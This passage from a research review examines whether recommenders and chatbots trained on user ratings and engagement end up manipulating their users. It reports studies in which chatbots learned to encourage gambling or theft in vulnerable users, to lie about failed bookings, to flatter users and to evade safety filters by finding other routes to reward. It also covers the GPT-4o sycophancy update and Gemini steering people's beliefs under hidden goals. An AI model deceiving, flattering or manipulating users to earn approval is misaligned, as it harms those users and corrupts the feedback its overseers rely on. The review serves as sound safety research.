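None of these audits and field experiments reports a deployed recommender that uses a path-specific objective. The ranking systems they describe mostly predict behaviour. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. In the studies above, outside researchers asked the questions about anger, hostility and wellbeing. It is unclear how much platforms learn about such states from their own surveys.

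Regular surveys are difficult to run. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports that very few readers using a news recommender built for research answered its weekly questions, even though the team kept them short. The paper also found little or no published work on how long a change to a recommender takes to affect people, or how long the effect lasts. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month and letting the recommender take the answer into account.

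Some audits don't model the user's mind. In *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) measure how far users can change their own recommendations by rating things differently, and how far other people's ratings can change those recommendations. Auditors can calculate both by changing ratings and observing the recommendations. A simple model that predicts ratings from lists of numbers gave users more control than a recurrent neural network did, but also left them more exposed to other people's ratings. However, the control score measures only the user's influence on the system, so a person whose opinions the system had changed could still score highly.

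To show that a real recommender manipulates users as the simulated ones did, researchers would need evidence that its recommendations change people, that the changed people click more, and that training favoured those recommendations because of the extra clicks. In the simulations, the first two are assumptions and the third is a result. Field experiments test only the first, and they use rankings that nobody had trained to manipulate. Kasirzadeh and Evans' criterion requires a second recommender, trained in a world where recommendations don't affect preferences. Researchers can train one in a simulation but not on a real platform.

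The angry tweets in Milli and colleagues' audit don't fill this gap, because an infuriating tweet can prompt a reader to reply immediately without changing what they will want later.

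## Evidence from dialogue systems

A chatbot can influence a user's report more directly than a recommender can, because it writes each reply for the person who will rate it, often in the same conversation. Researchers have trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users and seen manipulation emerge. The evidence about real users is more scattered, and comes from companies' accounts of their own training and from experiments on people's ratings, beliefs and moods.

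### Training on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot that started as a safety-trained version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. In most tasks, a second copy of the same model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up from users and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on these labels, collected new conversations with it, and repeated this until ratings stopped rising.

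They used four kinds of task. The last column of this table suggests where each result belongs in a causal graph of the rating.

| Task | What the chatbot learned | Route to the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing a personal problem, as in therapy | To encourage habits such as drinking, gambling or theft | The user likes hearing that the habit is fine |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | To say the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it | The user has a false belief about what happened |
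| Advising on whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks | The user tries it, enjoys it and rates later replies higher |
| Answering political questions | To agree strongly, even with extreme views | The user likes being agreed with |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit asked about taking medication from work to sell, and the trained chatbot compared this to a temporary loan. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful. The therapy and politics tasks ended after a single reply, so the chatbot was not giving up immediate reward for later reward, and a short training horizon did not prevent the harmful behaviour.

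At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy, where many people would prefer a difficult truth, so they made only some users vulnerable. When 2% were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' bad habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It recognised the vulnerable users from notes describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

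In follow-up tests, a user's favourite colour was an equally effective cue. When nothing at the start distinguished vulnerable users from others, the chatbot had to rely on the conversation itself. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users.

A user model with the same weights for everyone would miss most of this. Suppose encouragement raises vulnerable users' ratings by 5 points and leaves other ratings unchanged. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the average effect is 0.1 points. A designer who subtracts that average from every rating still leaves 4.9 of the 5 points in the reward for conversations with vulnerable users, which do the most harm. The graph needs a variable for the kind of user, and that variable should affect how strongly each route operates.

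### Safeguards and simulated users

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into the training. Even when it made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. It did improve the chatbots' scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, but those tests often failed to detect the problem. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original.

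The other safeguard was a language model that removed harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every task. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about failed bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. In the therapy and politics tasks, the filter caught most of the blatant cases, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter missed. When one route was blocked, the chatbot could still earn reward by finding another. Similarly, if a designer corrects for the influence of mood on users' reports, an AI can still influence those reports through trust.

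Asking the chatbot to reason before it replied did not help either. Its reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

These results all depend on simulated users. The researchers wrote the vulnerabilities into them, made the booking tool fail every time, and arranged for harmful actions to turn out well. The study can't show how many real people would reward such replies, but it does show that a model can learn in training to identify a small group who would, without being told who they are. Williams and colleagues also cite concurrent work by Wen and colleagues, in which language models trained on feedback from real people learned to convince evaluators that wrong answers were right.

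The result dates from 2024, and the models were small by today's standards. Since then, companies have published evidence from chatbots with millions of users.

### What thumbs-up data recorded at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 versions of the language model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict signals from users, such as a thumbs-up or another message within ten minutes. They found four biases that made these models unsuitable as a direct reward:

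| Bias | What the team observed | Place in the reporting process |
|---|---|---|
| Late feedback | Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but gave one to the final answer, so the model favoured long answers over questions | The benefit of an early reply reaches the report through a later one |
| Friendly endings | Users typically pressed thumbs-up at the end, when flattery and goodbyes are common | The end of the conversation prompts both the friendly words and the report |
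| Uneven ratios | The ratio of positive to negative feedback differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation | The use affects both the content of replies and how readily people press each button |
| Carry-over | The model relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier | Earlier mood affects the present report |

These biases can arise even if no reply has manipulated anyone. They make even the total effect hard to estimate, because replies with a thumbs-up differ from other replies in when and where they appear. A developer could deal with the last three biases by randomising the reply at a given point in a conversation, since both groups of users would then have the same earlier mood and intended use, and would be equally close to saying goodbye. Recording feedback until the conversation ends would help with the first bias. The developer would still have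 to separate the routes of influence, because a warm goodbye may also earn a thumbs-up by pleasing the user.

The twelfth version illustrates the risk of optimising a learned reward too hard. A reward model trained on user traffic scored it higher in 70.7% of comparisons, but engagement fell in a live test, and the version used far more emojis. Afterwards, the team tried to keep such win rates below 65%, and used the predictions of thumbs-up and continued chat only to help choose example replies for training. These measures limit how far training can exploit errors in the learned rewards, but they don't correct the errors.

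A smaller experiment with emojis is relevant to path-specific objectives. The team removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so using them could not raise the reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot imitated the style of earlier messages. Flattery might likewise persist after a designer stops rewarding it, if the training conversations already contain plenty of it.

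Seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public increased engagement in week-long randomised tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in engagement breadth and 19.4% in engagement depth. These are total effects on use, so they do not show whether people came back because the conversations benefited them.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including ones to memory, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

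The working example shows how a modest change in weights could do this. Suppose the main signal measures benefit correctly, and ratings make up a share $w$ of the reward:

$$\text{help: } 2(1 - w) + 2.8w = 2 + 0.8w$$

$$\text{flattery: } 0.5(1 - w) + 5.9w = 0.5 + 5.4w$$

Flattering users earns more reward than helping them once ratings make up more than about a third of the reward. A developer who tested a reward with a small share of ratings and found no problem would therefore learn little about what happens with a larger share.

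OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. A small group of users tried the new version in a randomised test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users' response. The randomised test was unlikely to reveal sycophancy because it measured users' approval, as the new reward did.

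In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, called any use of thumbs-up data risky because he doubted that anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong. In terms of the graph, he was worried about routes of influence that nobody had thought to include.

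The episode comes closest in this literature to demonstrating that rewarding users' reports makes a chatbot worse for them. The evidence is not clean, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison that isolated the thumbs-up signal. The replies that fuelled anger also suggest that a graph with a single arrow from good mood to approval is too simple, because people may approve of a reply that makes them feel worse if it takes their side.

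### Approval and later regret

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. Other AI models rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common of the severe ratings, but fewer than one in a thousand conversations received it.

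In a separate collection of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential received thumbs-up at above-average rates for all three kinds. The comparison is observational, and users often asked for the replies that put them at risk. Someone looking for confirmation of a theory may both prompt an agreeable reply and reward it, so the difference in approval does not measure the reply's effect. Sharma and colleagues also accept that some people may want to defer to an AI.

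In the few cases of actual harm, users differed in how soon they recognised it. In about 50, users had sent Claude-drafted messages to partners, former partners or relatives, and frequently regretted it at once, saying the words had not been their own. In about 50 others, users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories, often acting on them, and most still believed them.

A later rating would probably capture the first kind of harm but miss much of the second, so delaying the rating helps only when something outside the conversation can correct the user.

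Conversations that distorted beliefs also tended to escalate. Users sought validation, received it and built on it in their next message. The graph needs arrows from the user's belief to their next message, and from that message to the assistant's next reply. A designer who models only one reply would miss how small agreements accumulate.

### Manipulative tactics and changes of belief

Penalising manipulative language may not block the routes through belief, because the largest experiment on the subject suggests that the amount of such language is a poor guide to its effect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment, which consisted of nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden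 goal of changing their minds. A comparison group read one-sided information on cards.

In some conversations the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics. In the policy studies, this raised the share of replies containing such a tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not significantly increase how often participants changed their beliefs or acted on them. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in the direction the model argued for, while making participants doubt their surroundings or disparaging other groups was associated with more change.

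These are correlations between what happened in a conversation and how it ended. The model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting, so the appeal may not have caused the failure. Akbulut and colleagues also did not correct these results for multiple comparisons. Still, a graph with one variable for "manipulation" would combine tactics that may have opposite effects. Results differed between countries, particularly between India and the other two, so weights estimated in one population may be wrong in another.

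Whether people recognise a tactic seems to matter a lot. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot that secretly steered them towards a harmful belief. For about half of them, the interface began labelling the chatbot's tactics and hidden motives after its third reply.

| Measure | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
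| Average shift towards the harmful belief, out of 100 | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Average rise in confidence, out of 100 | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| How biased the advice seemed, out of 7 | 4.30 | 5.55 |

The labels greatly reduced the change in belief, so an effect measured in people who don't know they are being influenced may not apply to people who do. The labels made no detectable difference to confidence. Participants became about 11 points surer of their answers whether or not the chatbot had changed their beliefs much, so a designer can't treat a user's confidence as a sign that their beliefs haven't changed.

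At the end, Smith and colleagues told everyone what the chatbot had been trying to do and asked them to rate its advice again. Ratings fell in both groups. Since only people's beliefs about the source of the advice had changed, the fall is good evidence for an arrow from the user's opinion of the assistant to the report. The influence was useful here because people were correcting a mistake. A designer who cut that route would remove the effects of both inflated trust and well-founded distrust from the reward.

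Participants who saw the labels also rated the chatbot as less reliable, less ethical and less capable. Rewarding a system for such ratings would therefore give it an incentive to hide its tactics. Automatic detectors cannot yet identify these tactics dependably. The labels in the experiment came from the chatbot's own plan for each reply. When two researchers labelled 100 replies by hand, they agreed with each other only moderately, and a language model hardly agreed with them at all.

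### What people say they value and what they reward

Asking users what matters to them seems a natural way to choose the graph's variables. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared such answers with ratings in PRISM, a public dataset from 2023. The 1,396 participants first scored how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy, safety and creativity. They then rated 29,347 replies from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100, usually comparing several replies to the same prompt.

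Features outside the survey mattered at least as much as measures designed to match its questions. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more points, and a similar increase in lists and headings with 1.93 more. Refusals and reminders that the speaker was an AI were associated with 2.14 fewer points. Phrases expressing caution made almost no difference, although participants had rated the importance of safety at 80.5 out of 100 on average.

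This does not prove that people misunderstand themselves, because the count of cautious phrases may have been a poor measure of safety. It was barely related to how safe people thought a reply was. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' opinions of each model, people gave relatively higher ratings to models that were strong on the qualities they cared about.

Participants also found longer replies more factual and informative. Length may therefore affect the rating through perceived quality, and we can't tell from the data how much of that quality was real. A graph with an arrow straight from "factual accuracy" to the rating would hide the difference between actual and perceived accuracy. The designer needs a variable for each, because a chatbot can make its replies look more accurate by writing more.

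Concrete requests were more informative than general priorities. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. But the median participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate a person's weights well. Adding personal information improved predictions of which reply someone would prefer by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general improved them by 1.11 points. A separate user model for each person would need much longer histories.

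### Ratings now and wellbeing later

A four-week study by Kirk and colleagues provides the clearest randomised evidence that an assistant can appeal to people without improving their later wellbeing. People found a relationship-seeking assistant more engaging and likeable, and it improved their mood at first. That improvement faded as the conversations went on, and by the end their longer-term wellbeing had not improved. They stayed attached to the assistant even as they enjoyed it less.

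Attachment needs a separate variable from mood, because it changes slowly and can keep people using an assistant after the pleasure has gone. A model with only a mood variable would not capture this difference in timing. A designer who relied on an early survey would credit the system with a benefit that does not last. Kirk and colleagues also compared emotional conversations with other kinds, but this evidence is weaker because they did not randomise that comparison. They read it as a sign that emotional conversations may take time from something better, without doing direct harm.

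The effect of emotional support may also depend on whether people choose it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Emotional support made up 43.1% of conversations among those told to discuss personal matters, and 9.6% among those free to pick a topic. The support was better only for people who had chosen it, but it shifted preferences even in those who had not. Ratings from users who seek out support would therefore overstate what it does for others, and a chatbot could change what people want without helping them.

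Some effects on wellbeing may occur outside the conversation. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. A star rating of a conversation would not record that route, because it runs through the rest of the user's life. The study did not randomise use, so loneliness could be a cause of heavy use as well as a result, and only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey.

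High ratings and lasting benefit can also go together. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), one session with a chatbot that helped people rethink their beliefs about a breakup led to a sustained fall in distress. Users scored their willingness to recommend it at 7.92 out of 10, against 5.80 in a comparison group who only completed surveys in an app. During the session, 61.7% reported a sudden insight, compared with 19.3% of the other group. If those insights reduced distress, they did so by changing beliefs, and a designer who approved no routes through beliefs would give the chatbot no credit for the benefit.
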